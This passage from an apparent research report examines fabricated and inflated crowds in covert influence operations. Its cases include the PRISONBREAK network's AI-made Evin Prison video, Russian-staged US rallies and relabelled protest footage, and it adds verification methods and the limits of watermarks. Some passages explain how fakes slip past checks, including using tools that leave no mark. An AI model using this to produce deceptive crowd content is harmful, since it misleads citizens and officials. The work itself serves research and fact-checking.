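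Nobody in these experiments risked execution or a long prison sentence. The Hong Kong students came closest, because police had used tear gas on protesters before, but the 2016 march was peaceful and legal. The 61 million users in the Facebook experiment presumably included some soldiers, but they were deciding whether to vote, not whether to disobey an order.

The deterrent effect found in Hong Kong is the result most likely to reverse in a mutiny. Cantoni and colleagues expect it mainly in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. In a single uprising that will either topple the ruler or fail, they think larger numbers are more likely to attract people than deter them. Mutineers are in much the same position as protesters where all protest is illegal. A crackdown is almost certain whatever their numbers, and each extra participant lowers the risk to the others.

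Officers also have fewer chances to leave the work to others. A student who expects a large march can stay home and still benefit from it, but a commander ordered to clear the square by morning has to decide for himself whether to obey. Someone without such orders can wait to see what happens, so the Hong Kong effect might persist among staff officers and ministers even if it disappears among commanders in the field.

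The same false report could therefore have opposite effects on protesters and soldiers. A claim that half a million people will march tomorrow might encourage a commander to refuse his orders, but it might also persuade tired protesters that they can stay home. If they do, the commander will see a smaller crowd, and the claim will have weakened the evidence he can check for himself.

The difference in influence between anonymous numbers and close friends should also apply to defection, and may well be greater among officers, who know one another and depend on one another's decisions. An announcement that tens of thousands of unnamed officials have defected resembles the Facebook message that showed a count but no friends' faces.

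Even an effect as small as Facebook's could matter in some groups. A shift of 0.39 percentage points among 1,000 officers is about four people, which can be enough to start a cascade in a threshold model.

The Belgian results on police may also carry over, since a minister who fears for the government has stronger reasons than a town councillor to want a large crowd under control. The first officials to react to an inflated crowd could be those who order arrests, and real protesters would face the police even if the rest of the crowd did not exist.

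## Field studies of covert account networks

Researchers can rarely study a covert operation until somebody leaks its files, a court publishes a list of its accounts, or its operators make a mistake that links the accounts. Most of the resulting evidence shows what the operators posted, and much less of it shows what anybody did in response.

### Government writers in China and South Korea

The operations that first shaped this research are now history. They predate language models, and people wrote the posts by hand.

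In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from the archive that people had written at the government's direction while posing as ordinary citizens. Extrapolating from the district to the whole country, the researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

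In the posts found in the leaked emails, the Chinese government's covert writers mostly cheered for China, its revolutionary history and other symbols of the regime, and they coordinated their timing. Almost none of the posts argued with the government's critics, although most journalists and academics had assumed that these writers did so. King and colleagues infer that the government wants to distract people from events that could lead to collective action. An official who read such posts during local unrest would see what looked like contented neighbours talking about something else. A government can therefore use fake citizens to hide discontent without claiming that a loyal crowd exists. The emails record what the writers produced, so they cannot show how many readers the posts distracted.

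In 2012, the South Korean secret service ran a covert campaign using Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary voters. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2020), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, took their list of accounts from court proceedings, so they did not have to guess which ones were fake. The accounts had only a limited impact on political discussion by Twitter's own measures of influence.

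### Russian-made rallies with real marchers

The summary of special counsel Robert Mueller's report, reprinted in U.S. Congress (2023), describes how employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg, posed as American grassroots groups to stage in-person rallies in the United States. They contacted Trump supporters and campaign officials to organise the rallies. Mueller's team found no evidence that any American had conspired with the agency.

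Mueller's team counted dozens of rallies organized by the Internet Research Agency, beginning with a "confederate rally" in Houston in November 2015. Some drew hundreds of people and others few or none, according to the passages quoted in KUT's *Confederate rally in Houston cited in Mueller report* (2019). Bangor Daily News' *Russians got thousands of Americans to RSVP for phony political events* (2018) reproduces the figures Facebook gave Congress for the online response. The agency's pages created 129 events. About 338,300 accounts viewed them, and about 62,500 marked that they were going. Facebook had no data on whether the events took place.

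Promises to attend turned out to be a poor guide to attendance.

| Event | Said they were going | Came |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Trump flash mobs in Florida, August 2016 | Hundreds | As few as a handful at some |
| Rallies advertised in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, 2016 | No figure | No evidence of anyone |
| Anti-Trump march in New York, 12 November 2016 | 16,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 |

The first two rows come from TribLive, which checked social media archives and news reports. Bellingcat's *Florida Trump Flash Mobs Organized by the Russian "Troll Factory"* (2017) also found that turnout in Florida was small and that the flash mobs got little attention beyond a small circle of social media posts. One organiser of a small rally in Scranton, Pennsylvania, later could not remember exactly how it had come about.

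The New York march was the exception. The Hill's *Thousands attended protest organized by Russians on Facebook* describes it as apparently the agency's most successful known effort. A Facebook page called BlackMattersUS announced the march a few days after the presidential election. MITH (2016), a research institute at the University of Maryland, has archived one of the advertisements, which the agency created the day before the march. Facebook showed it 17,488 times, and users clicked on it 1,625 times.

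The agency probably had little to do with the size of that crowd. Protests against Trump were already drawing thousands in several cities, and BuzzFeed, in a passage quoted by Political Wire (2017), pointed out that it wasn't hard to get New Yorkers to an anti-Trump protest in those weeks. Many of the marchers might have gone to another protest that weekend without this one. In Florida, where there was no similar anger to draw on, the agency got a handful of people.

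The marchers were real and presumably sincere. Someone who counted heads in Union Square would have been right about the turnout and roughly right about how the marchers felt, but the organiser was fake. At the time, PBS (2016) called BlackMatters a nonprofit news outlet focused on black issues. A reader would have wrongly concluded that there was an independent American group able to put thousands of people on the street at a few days' notice.

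### PRISONBREAK

The clearest case of an operation that used AI to call for an uprising comes from Iran. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites and began what became known as the Twelve-Day War. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, describe a network of 53 accounts on X that posed as Iranians and urged others to overthrow the Islamic Republic. They work mostly at Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, and they named the network PRISONBREAK. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, a co-author, had spotted the first 37 accounts. Several traits linked the accounts:

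- Nearly all date from 2023, and 23 of the 53 from August of that year.
- Only about 0.5% of their posts appeared before 2025, and all of those were reposts.
- About half used the same obscure email domain to register.
- At least 75% of the posts came through X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone.
- The accounts became active at about 9:30 a.m. Tehran time and wound down after 6:30 p.m.
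- Thirty of them had profile pictures that partly or fully hid the face. Many of the pictures can be found on Pinterest, a photo-sharing site.

Some of these traits have innocent explanations. Iranians who want the government gone have good reason to hide their faces, and office workers also post during office hours. The shared email domain is much harder to explain, and so is the fact that dozens of accounts became active in the same month after a year or more of near silence. Fittarelli and colleagues have high confidence that the network was coordinated and inauthentic, and the combination of traits supports that conclusion.

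### The Evin Prison video

On 23 June Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said that 80 people died. The network's posts followed the strikes closely.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account posts about an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another posts an AI-made video of a strike on the prison's entrance |
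| 12:06 | An apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:09 | A third account claims to have heard the explosions |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts calling on people to go to the prison and free the prisoners |

Several international news outlets republished the video as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. The bombing it showed did take place, which probably made the video easier to believe. Other posts told people the area was safe.

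The calls to march got almost no organic engagement, meaning reactions from real users rather than from the network or paid accounts. The exception was a post with a professionally edited video, which got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. No march followed. Iranian security forces took control of the prison that afternoon and moved the prisoners elsewhere.

The failure is weak evidence about AI-made footage in general. The network was asking people to approach a building that had been attacked less than half an hour earlier, in a city full of security forces. Even a genuine appeal from a well-known dissident might have failed. The difference in response is still informative. Journalists, who risked having to publish a correction, accepted the video within hours, but nobody risked their life to act on the appeal that came with it.

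### Fabricated protests and fleeing officials

The network came closest to creating a synthetic crowd in the days before the prison strike. From 20 to 22 June, it urged Iranians to go to their balconies at 8 p.m. and shout "Death to Khamenei", a form of protest that real Iranians had used before. It then presented at least nine videos and 23 posts as evidence that they were doing so. Almost all the videos were of poor quality and showed nobody shouting.

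Fittarelli and colleagues traced several of the videos. Three accounts posted videos of protests supposedly filmed in their own neighbourhoods, but the videos had appeared elsewhere up to a week earlier. In another video, the picture looped but the sound did not, and the chanting seemed to be a shortened copy of the audio from a clip shared by VOA Farsi, an American-funded broadcaster. The operators gave an existing recording of a few voices in the dark a new place and date, which made one neighbourhood's protest look like several without their needing to generate a crowd.

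These videos drew between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, far more than the network's usual posts, but few reactions. The network posted its material in discussion groups on X, including one with 17,600 members who promise to follow one another, and Fittarelli and colleagues suspect that it also paid for promotion. Some of the views may have come from these efforts, so the view counts are weak evidence of how many Iranians watched the videos, and even weaker evidence of how many went to their balconies.

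The network also faked reports of defection. On 16 June its oldest account posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article reporting that 90 members of the regime had fled the country. The account claimed that the BBC had deleted the article within five minutes, which would explain why readers couldn't find it. The BBC confirmed that it had never published the article. Another account linked to a nonexistent news story about the fall of a Revolutionary Guards command centre in Tehran.

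For an Iranian officer, the invented article was potentially more dangerous than the chanting because it gave a number and a respected source, and it concerned his own superiors. He could have tested it with a few phone calls if the people he needed to reach were still answering during a bombing campaign. Fittarelli and colleagues did not measure whether any official saw it.

### Who ran PRISONBREAK

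Fittarelli and colleagues could not conclusively attribute the network. They rate it highly likely that an Israeli government agency ran it, directly or through a contractor. They rate the likelihood of American involvement as medium-high and of any other government's involvement as low. The first two ratings can't both be probabilities above one half unless the two governments worked together, so the labels are best read as a ranking.

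Fittarelli and colleagues argue mainly from timing. They consider it very unlikely that anyone without advance knowledge of the strike could have prepared the video and posted it while the bombs were still falling. This evidence is good but not decisive, because the video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and they accept that a professional group might conceivably have made it at short notice. The edited video that accompanied the appeal to march appeared within an hour of the last strike, and improvisation is less plausible when two finished videos were ready so quickly.

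The other evidence is weaker. The posting hours fit a working day in Israel, but also one in Eastern Europe or much of the Middle East. Days off would be a better clue than hours, because Israel's working week runs from Sunday to Thursday. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the prison video, but so did news organisations with no connection to it.

Another link involves TelAviv_Tehran, an account that openly used an AI-generated presenter to promote friendship between Israelis and Iranians. It posted its own AI-made video of the prison on fire four minutes after PRISONBREAK's video appeared. Fittarelli and colleagues examined 83 accounts that had reposted one of TelAviv_Tehran's messages. Seventy looked like accounts that sell engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK posts. The researchers conclude with medium confidence that TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK coordinated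 at least in part. The overlap could also arise if both bought engagement from the same supplier, but that would not explain why their videos appeared four minutes apart.

Dawn's *Israel funded campaigns pushing for return of monarchy in Iran* (2025) summarises an investigation of a separate campaign by the Israeli newspapers Haaretz and TheMarker. They reported that a private body with Israeli government support funded an operation run from Israel, which recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on X and Instagram using AI tools. The accounts promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. The newspapers relied on people with direct knowledge of the project, whereas Citizen Lab relied on traces left by the PRISONBREAK accounts. The known link between the two campaigns is that some PRISONBREAK accounts used a pro-Pahlavi hashtag and shared his speeches, though L'Orient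 Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* treats them as one network.

Pahlavi, whose supporters later announced a register of would-be defectors, visited Israel in early 2023. When reporters asked how people had responded to the visit, he told them to look at social media, saying the answer was "right before your eyes". These reports do not show that the campaign was already running then or that he knew of it. But once such a campaign exists, reporters can no longer judge the public's response from social media, even if the politician has real followers.

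The operation may also have helped the government it was meant to weaken. Raz Zimmt of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies told the newspapers that promoting Pahlavi reinforces Khamenei's claim that Israel and the United States want to turn Iran back into a client monarchy. Fake accounts used the same slogan that real Iranians shouted from their balconies, so an official who wants to dismiss those Iranians can point to Citizen Lab's findings.

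### An intelligence service on its own work

In May 2026 the founder of an influence branch in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described its work to the newspaper Israel Hayom. *Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026) identifies him only as O. The branch dates from 2021, and its mandate covered Iran and Lebanon. It polled Iranians and built a system of fictitious accounts, which a source called a "poison machine". It also worked with real influencers and created others with AI.

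The article makes Citizen Lab's first explanation more plausible because it shows that an Israeli agency had the motive, the tools and the right target, but it does not mention PRISONBREAK or connect the agency to any of the 53 accounts. O. has an interest in the branch's reputation, so his claims about its effects need more caution than his admission that it exists.

O. says the branch concluded that Iranians were dissatisfied but terrified, because the regime had persuaded them that it knew everything. The branch therefore tried to make the regime look weak. At the start of the June 2025 war, it released blurred photographs of Mossad agents operating inside Iran. In terms of Edmond's model of regime change, it was trying to lower citizens' estimates of the regime's strength rather than raise their estimates of the crowd's size, though joining a protest also seems safer when the regime looks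 weak.

One success that the article credits to the Mossad used a genuine photograph rather than a fake crowd. In November 2022, as protests over the hijab were spreading through Iran, the news site Iran International published an old photograph of Rostam Ghasemi, a government minister, embracing a woman who was not wearing a hijab. He resigned within days, officially for health reasons. According to Ilnai, the Mossad had held the photograph since 2011 and leaked it. If so, the leak removed a member of the elite, although he did not defect.

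The branch's work on the public produced fewer results. The protests of December 2025 started among the merchants of Tehran's bazaar, whom a source described as part of the regime's base. The branch had been cultivating young people and supporters of Pahlavi, and the source said the branch had "no connection" to the protests. An intelligence service has reasons to deny a role in an uprising, but this denial is somewhat more believable because it amounts to admitting that the protests surprised the branch. The Iranian government had still not fallen by the time of the interview, after a second war.

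### Mexico's "Generation Z" march

A march in Mexico City on 15 November 2025 shows that online amplification and real turnout can occur together. Anger had been rising since Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, was murdered on 1 November. He had demanded tougher action against organised crime. A group called Generación Z México called a national march against violence and corruption.

Two days before the march, Miguel Elorza presented an analysis at President Claudia Sheinbaum's daily press conference, where he runs a section on false news. Infodemia MX's *Behind the “Gen Z” March* (2025) reports his claim that politicians, commentators and former presidents were promoting the march through a network of coordinated accounts. According to Courthouse News, he counted 179 TikTok accounts and 359 Facebook groups that had become active in October and November, some of them bots, and put the cost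 of the campaign at about $4.9 million. He concluded that the march was not the work of a spontaneous youth movement.

The organisers described themselves as a "civic and non-partisan" youth movement, according to *2025 Mexican protests*. They demanded a vote on recalling Sheinbaum and independence for the electoral authorities. They had a powerful ally in a businessman who owed 50 billion pesos in tax. Mexico Daily Post's *A crowd supports the Generation Z demonstration in Mexico* (2025) reports that he was among the first to amplify the movement's messages and publicly supported the march. Open support from a rich man with a grievance is ordinary politics, unlike running bots, but both can make a movement look bigger than it is.

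International IDEA's *Mexico* (2025) estimates that about 17,000 people attended the Gen Z protest in Mexico City. Most were over 30, according to an El País report cited in Buttermann's *Mexico's Gen Z protest draws older crowd as violence mars rally* (2025). Verza's *Gen Z protests hit Mexico City as revolts over crime and corruption* (2025) puts attendance at only "several thousand" and notes strong support from older backers of opposition parties.

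Both sides could therefore be partly right. Bots may have spread the call, and thousands of real people certainly answered it. The "Generation Z" label was the least accurate part, because the marchers were largely from that generation's parents' age group. An official would have learned little from the march about whether young Mexicans had turned against the government, but it was decent evidence that the opposition could still draw a large crowd, whoever had paid for the TikTok accounts.

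By the government's figures, the campaign cost $4.9 million, or about $290 per marcher if it produced the whole crowd. The Moldovan party branch whose accounts reached a court had paid about $32 per attendance, a rate at which $4.9 million would cover some 150,000 attendances. Either the cost estimate is too high, or the campaign had aims other than turnout, or it was remarkably inefficient.

Two other marches help separate the effect of the campaign from that of the grievance. On 7 November, between 70,000 and 80,000 people marched in Uruapan, where Manzo had been mayor. That was more than four times the turnout in the capital on 15 November, though Uruapan is a much smaller city. A second Generation Z march in Mexico City on 20 November drew nearly a hundred people, according to *From Geriatric to Ghosted* (Poy, Jiménez and Hernández, 2025), a report from the left-wing newspaper La Jornada.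 If the accounts could summon a crowd by themselves, this march should have been larger. However, the operators might have stopped posting, and the violence on 15 November, which injured about 120 people, could have kept others away.

### Measured effects on voters

The best measurement of a covert network's effect on its audience concerns the Russian agency that called the American rallies. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked survey answers from nearly 1,500 Americans to the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 election. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the agency's posts and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting.

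The pattern of exposure helps to explain this. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures, and strong Republicans saw the most. The agency mostly reached people who already agreed with the candidate it favoured, and those people saw far more posts from ordinary news media and politicians than from the agency.

This is a strong reason to doubt that bulk posting changes many votes. It applies less directly to defection. A survey of 1,500 people can rule out large average effects but not a change of mind in a few of them, and a few may be enough when the audience is a general staff. Reaching only 1% of a country is a failure for an operator who wants to win an election, but it may be a success for one who wants defections if that 1% includes most of the officers. Eady and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had attended a rally, and they studied Twitter, while the agency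 organised its rallies largely on Facebook.

### The operations nobody caught

All of these findings come from exposed operations, which may differ from those that remain undetected. PRISONBREAK was discovered because its accounts shared hashtags, working hours and a dormant period. Linvill might never have noticed a network whose accounts had varied histories and posted at odd hours.

Some invented figures show how misleading a sample of exposed operations can be. Suppose that half of 100 operations are careless and half are careful, and that investigators expose 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. They would then know of 45 operations, 40 of them careless. If careful operations succeed half the time and careless ones never do, a quarter of all operations succeed, but only about one in 18 of the exposed ones does.

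The bias can also run the other way. Journalists and prosecutors are more likely to notice a campaign that brings thousands of people into the street than one that nobody reads, so exposed operations may look more effective than the average. Among the Russian rallies, for example, the one in New York received far more attention than those that nobody attended. It is unknown which bias is larger, and the answer probably differs between countries.

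In a rare direct comparison, King and colleagues checked 128 posts by people whom other Chinese users had accused of writing for the government against leaked posts proven to be the government's. About 65% of the accused users' posts taunted foreign countries or argued over politics, and only 5% were cheerleading, which made up most of the leaked posts. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer and a blogger known for criticising the government. A study that relied on public accusations would have misjudged both the operation's members and its purpose.

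Leaks and court records avoid that error, but they depend on a disloyal insider, a hacker or a change of government. South Korea's list of accounts became public because a court could investigate the secret service, and few courts under a threatened ruler can do that. Researchers also mainly study public platforms such as X, where they can collect data. If an operator sent invented messages from fellow officers to the private phones of twenty commanders, there would be no public posts to analyse, and the commanders who believed the messages would have little reason to come forward.

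## Fabricated pictures and videos of crowds

Someone can fake footage of a crowd by inventing a protest, making a real one look larger, or putting a false place or date on genuine footage of another event. These methods leave different traces, so a checker who looks only for signs of AI will miss many fakes.

### Protests that never happened

In the spring and summer of 2026, Facebook and TikTok users shared videos of large British demonstrations that never took place. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* examines one from 21 May, which cuts from an aerial view of packed streets to a man complaining about energy bills and immigration. A real march, Unite the Kingdom, had taken place in central London five days earlier, which probably made the clip more believable. In slow motion, the flags behind the man merge, and the streets don't match any in London. A month earlier,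 another clip supposedly showed more than 500 people protesting against the government in Birmingham. Some of the cars and buses in it travel backwards, and West Midlands Police told Full Fact that they knew of no such protest.

The people who made these videos may not have cared about British politics. Payne describes a series of them in *London Calling To Stop Falling For Fake UK Protest Videos*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Arrows point to the like and share buttons, and viewers are asked to comment with the name of their city. Two of the accounts mostly posted AI-generated models making romantic pitches, along with a few protests. Payne concludes that the aim was engagement. Whatever the motive, such footage makes a commander trying to read a crisis more likely to see a crowd when there is none.

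Some invented footage comes closer to showing defection. *Iranian pro-Israel chant video is AI-generated* (Williams, 2025) examines an AI-generated clip of young Iranians chanting "we love Israel" during the June 2025 war. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that the New York Times found more than 110 AI fakes in two weeks during the US-Israeli war with Iran that began in February 2026, including some that showed nonexistent soldiers protesting.

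### A small rally made large

On 15 April 2025, fewer than a hundred supporters of the Awami League, the party of Bangladesh's ousted prime minister Sheikh Hasina, marched through part of Dhaka. Two days later, edited footage of the march on Facebook showed thousands of people. One copy drew nearly 400,000 views.

Munmun found the original footage in news reports. The buildings, an unfinished footbridge and an upside-down banner were the same in both versions, but the editor had filled the gaps between marchers, blurred the lettering on the buses and replaced the slogans on the soundtrack. Two men near the front of the march also appeared as women in the edited version.

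An enlarged crowd can pass checks that an invented one would fail. An official who telephoned a colleague in Dhaka would have learned that the rally took place, and anyone who checked the street against a map would have found that it matched. Only someone who had been there or had the original video could have told the official that the crowd was tiny.

### Crowds from another place or year

Passing off real footage as a different event doesn't require AI. In January 2026, people shared a clip of fires and street fighting as footage of "massive crowds" in Tehran, and one post had nearly a million views. Full Fact traced the clip to Thessaloniki in Greece, where young people had fought police after a rap concert the previous November.

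Crowd footage was also relabelled to show support for the Iranian government. The Indian fact-checker Factly found that footage of a supposed pro-government rally showed the January 2020 funeral procession of General Qasem Soleimani. After the supreme leader Ali Khamenei died in February 2026, a user posted footage said to show "millions" at his funeral. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) identified it as the 2025 funeral of Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in Beirut. People at a funeral may be mourning, curious or under pressure to attend, so even correctly labelled footage would be weak evidence of support for a government.

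A false date can be harder to notice than a false country. After the May 2026 march in London, thousands of users shared footage of a crowd crossing Westminster Bridge as if it showed that march. The footage showed real supporters of the same movement, but at a march eight months earlier. Full Fact's *Video of 2025 Unite the Kingdom protest shared as last weekend’s march* (2026) points out that the 2026 route stayed north of the Thames.

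### What people could see during Iran's shutdown

On 8 January 2026, during mass protests and a violent crackdown, the Iranian government cut off the internet for an estimated 92 million people. Earlier shutdowns had left domestic services such as banking running, but this one also hit the national network. According to *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026), the authorities reportedly jammed the satellite service Starlink, while government leaders kept using X and Telegram. *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (Filterwatch, 2026) reports that only 3% of devices inside Iran responded to tests at the worst point.

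Factnameh found in *Who Had Access to the Internet During the Shutdown?* that the news agency ISNA's channel resumed on 15 January, the newspaper Hamshahri's on 16 January, and the newspaper Shargh's on 21 January. Some channels resumed just as officials associated with them were publishing comments against the protests.

Genuine videos almost stopped reaching people outside Iran. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, said in GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran's Protest Crackdown* that some people got online for half an hour or an hour at a time and sent what they had stored on their phones. His team could usually tell that a clip was recent, but could no longer tell which day it was filmed.

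By 14 January 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard had identified seven AI-generated videos of the protests in Iran, with a total of about 3.5 million views. Chopra (2026), in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*, reports that the videos came from both sides. Opponents of the government shared a clip of women smashing a vehicle of the Basij, a paramilitary force, while government supporters shared videos of counter-protests that never happened.

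The shortage of footage also favoured the government's real rallies. DW's *AI fakes and old videos mislead on Iran protests* (2026) notes that these were easier to authenticate because they took place openly and international photo agencies covered them. Farhad Souzanchi, Factnameh's editor, told DW that the state arranged the rallies and provided placards and transport. An observer who accepted only verified footage would therefore have seen a disproportionate number of loyal crowds compared with hostile ones.

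Most Iranians could not have seen the fakes on X during those days, but the leaders who still had access could. The shutdown may have protected ordinary soldiers from false reports of collapse while leaving some of the most powerful officials exposed to them.

### How a checker tests a clip

A disputed shot from Boston shows how the checks work. On 18 October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC broadcast an aerial view of a huge crowd on Boston Common, a public park, at one of that day's "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump. Users on X said that the footage dated from 2017. A checker can test such a claim in five steps:

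1. **Find the place.** Thompson (2025), in *MSNBC Did NOT Broadcast Old Footage From 2017*, compared the shot with a satellite view. The 2017 footage was centred on a different part of the Common, near its bandstand.
2. **Match buildings and shadows.** Fixed objects such as towers and road junctions should stand in the right positions relative to one another. A shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. At 11:35 a.m. the sun stands about 37° above Boston on 18 October and about 56° on 19 August, the date of the 2017 protest. A person 1.8 metres tall would therefore cast a shadow of about 2.4 metres in October but only 1.2 metres in August.
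3. **Look for other cameras.** A local station had shown the same scene live at 11:15, twenty minutes before MSNBC. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, found similar views on four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire.
4. **Search for earlier copies.** PolitiFact recommends putting a screenshot into a reverse-image search. An older copy proves that the date is false, as it did with the clip from Thessaloniki.
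5. **Read any provenance mark.** Such a mark is data or a hidden watermark in the file that records how somebody made it.

The results differ between the three kinds of fake.

| Check | Invented protest | Enlarged rally | Relabelled crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Often matches nowhere | Matches | Matches somewhere else, or the right place on another date |
| Other cameras | Show nothing | Show a smaller crowd | Show the original event |
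| Earlier copies | Usually none | The unedited footage | The same footage |
| Provenance mark | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

The value of checking for other footage depends heavily on where the event supposedly happened. Suppose, for illustration, that a fabricated protest has no second video 95% of the time, while a real protest in an open city has none 1% of the time. The absence of a second video is then 95 times as likely for a fake. If an internet shutdown raises that 1% to 70%, the ratio falls to about 1.4. A lone clip from Birmingham therefore deserves far more suspicion than one from Tehran during a shutdown.

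Fact-checkers can still verify some images when material is scarce, though it takes hours or days. BBC Verify received 392 photographs of bodies from a mortuary in south Tehran. Many of the bodies had a paper dated 9 January. The journalists matched five legible names with reports of deaths and found that the background fitted a video they had already verified. EBU Spotlight's *The data stays on* describes how broadcasters confirmed the location of a video from the Kahrizak mortuary by comparing its buildings with satellite images and an architect's drawing.

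### What a provenance mark proves

SynthID is a watermark that Google developed. The software that generates a picture, video or sound adds a slight pattern that people cannot perceive but a detector can recognise. In a May 2026 check, Full Fact described SynthID as covering content from Google or OpenAI tools. It found the watermark in both the picture and the sound of the cost-of-living video.

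A SynthID mark is strong evidence that one of these tools produced or altered the file, but it does not show how much of the file is artificial. When Summers's team at the Australian news agency AAP tested a suspect image, Google's detector reported that "all or part" of it came from Google's AI. A mark also does not prove that the event never happened. Sardarizadeh found people using AI to sharpen or dramatise genuine footage from Iran, and a tool that adds SynthID would mark such a clip too. In the Birmingham case, Full Fact concluded that the whole clip was artificial only after examining the traffic, the signs and the layout of the square.

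Content credentials are signed records attached to files under a standard from the industry group C2PA. A record can list the camera or software that produced the file and any later edits. The signature lets a checker confirm who signed the record and whether anyone has changed the file since. If the checker trusts the signer, the record is good evidence of the file's history, but it does not confirm the caption. For example, someone could present a photograph of a funeral as a rally, and the signature would still be valid.

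A missing mark doesn't prove that a clip is genuine or fake. Many cameras and AI tools add no mark, a screenshot normally doesn't keep the signed record, and heavy editing can damage a watermark. If 60% of casual fakes carried a detectable mark and no genuine clips did, finding no mark would lower the probability that a clip is fake from 50% to about 29%. But an operator who wanted to deceive an army would choose a tool that leaves no mark, so the check wouldn't help detect his fakes.

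Even a visible AI watermark often fails to warn viewers. In 2025 a TikTok account posted videos of invented anti-government rallies in China that carried the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Lingua Sinica's *Manufacturing Dissent* reports that many commenters still believed the videos and expressed solidarity. A video of a supposed British "No Kings" protest carried the logo of Google's video generator, Veo, and reached 154,000 views on X (Briceño, 2025, *Video that supposedly shows ‘No Kings’ protest in the United Kingdom isn’t real*). Labels also get lost when people repost a clip. The woman who made a video of Iranians marching with phone lights said on Instagram that she had used AI, but DW found that many people who reposted it did not mention this.

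### Real crowds dismissed as fake

Once people know that crowds can be faked, anyone embarrassed by a real crowd can call it fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, held a rally in an aircraft hangar near Detroit. Four days later Trump wrote that she had used AI to invent the crowd and that "there was nobody there". *Donald Trump is wrong* (Czopek, 2024) traced the claim from obscure blogs that questioned the photographs to users on X who argued that reflections on Harris's plane showed an empty runway. One post calling the crowd fake had more than 14.4 million views by the evening of 12 August.

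Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the photograph with two detection models and found no sign of AI. Dozens of photographs and videos from journalists showed the same scene. This evidence established that the crowd existed but not how large it was. The Harris campaign put it at 15,000, while the local reports that Czopek cites mentioned only "thousands".

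The accusation against the Boston footage was more modest, namely that a broadcaster had used an old tape. Senator Ted Cruz repeated this false claim in a post that later disappeared from his account. A proposed correction on X made the same mistake, although it accepted that tens of thousands had attended.

Chatbots have made it easier to dispute footage of crowds. In September 2025 London's Metropolitan Police published a video of the Unite the Kingdom crowd, and X's chatbot Grok wrongly called it footage from a 2020 protest. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally didn’t show a 2020 protest* (2025) used landmarks to show that Grok had the street wrong as well as the year. In February 2026 users cited Grok to dispute a video of a pro-government rally in the Iranian province of Ilam. Fars, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, denied that the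 footage was artificial, according to The New Region's *IRGC-affiliated media denies alleged doctoring of pro-Iranian gov’t protest video* (2026). Fars had an obvious interest in denying it, but Grok's answer was hardly better evidence.

A government's record of faking also makes its genuine rallies harder to believe. Iran International, a news outlet critical of the Iranian government, reported that users doubted one state video because the trees looked too green for January. It also noted that state television had earlier misrepresented 2022 footage of Russian missile launches.

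In Detroit and Boston, journalists could refute the accusation quickly because so many cameras were present. A government that has cut off the internet and kept foreign reporters out can make the same accusation without risking a quick rebuttal. Prakash warns that Iran's internet shutdown made it easy for the country's rulers to present real footage as Western deepfakes. Such a claim gives an officer who would rather obey his orders a respectable reason to ignore what he has seen.

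### Satellite images

Companies and governments decide who sees satellite images, though the images can seem independent of the parties to a dispute. The American company Planet Labs runs more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). Its competitors include Vantor, formerly Maxar, and Europe's Airbus. The European Union's Copernicus programme supplies less detailed images. American operators need a government licence that allows officials to order them to withhold images. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control.

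The satellite company Planet usually releases high-resolution images within hours, as Al-Monitor (2026) reports, but in March 2026 it delayed those of the Middle East by four days and then by two weeks. In April it withheld them indefinitely at the U.S. government's request, according to Shakil (2026). Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reports that the EU later agreed to delay Copernicus images of the Gulf by 24 hours. By November, Planet had restored part of its service. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) cites a former American official who said that Chinese suppliers had quickly offered images of the same places.

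Even an unrestricted daily satellite image can easily miss a crowd. An image taken at 10:30 in the morning will not show people who gather at dusk, so an empty square in it is not evidence that they stayed home.

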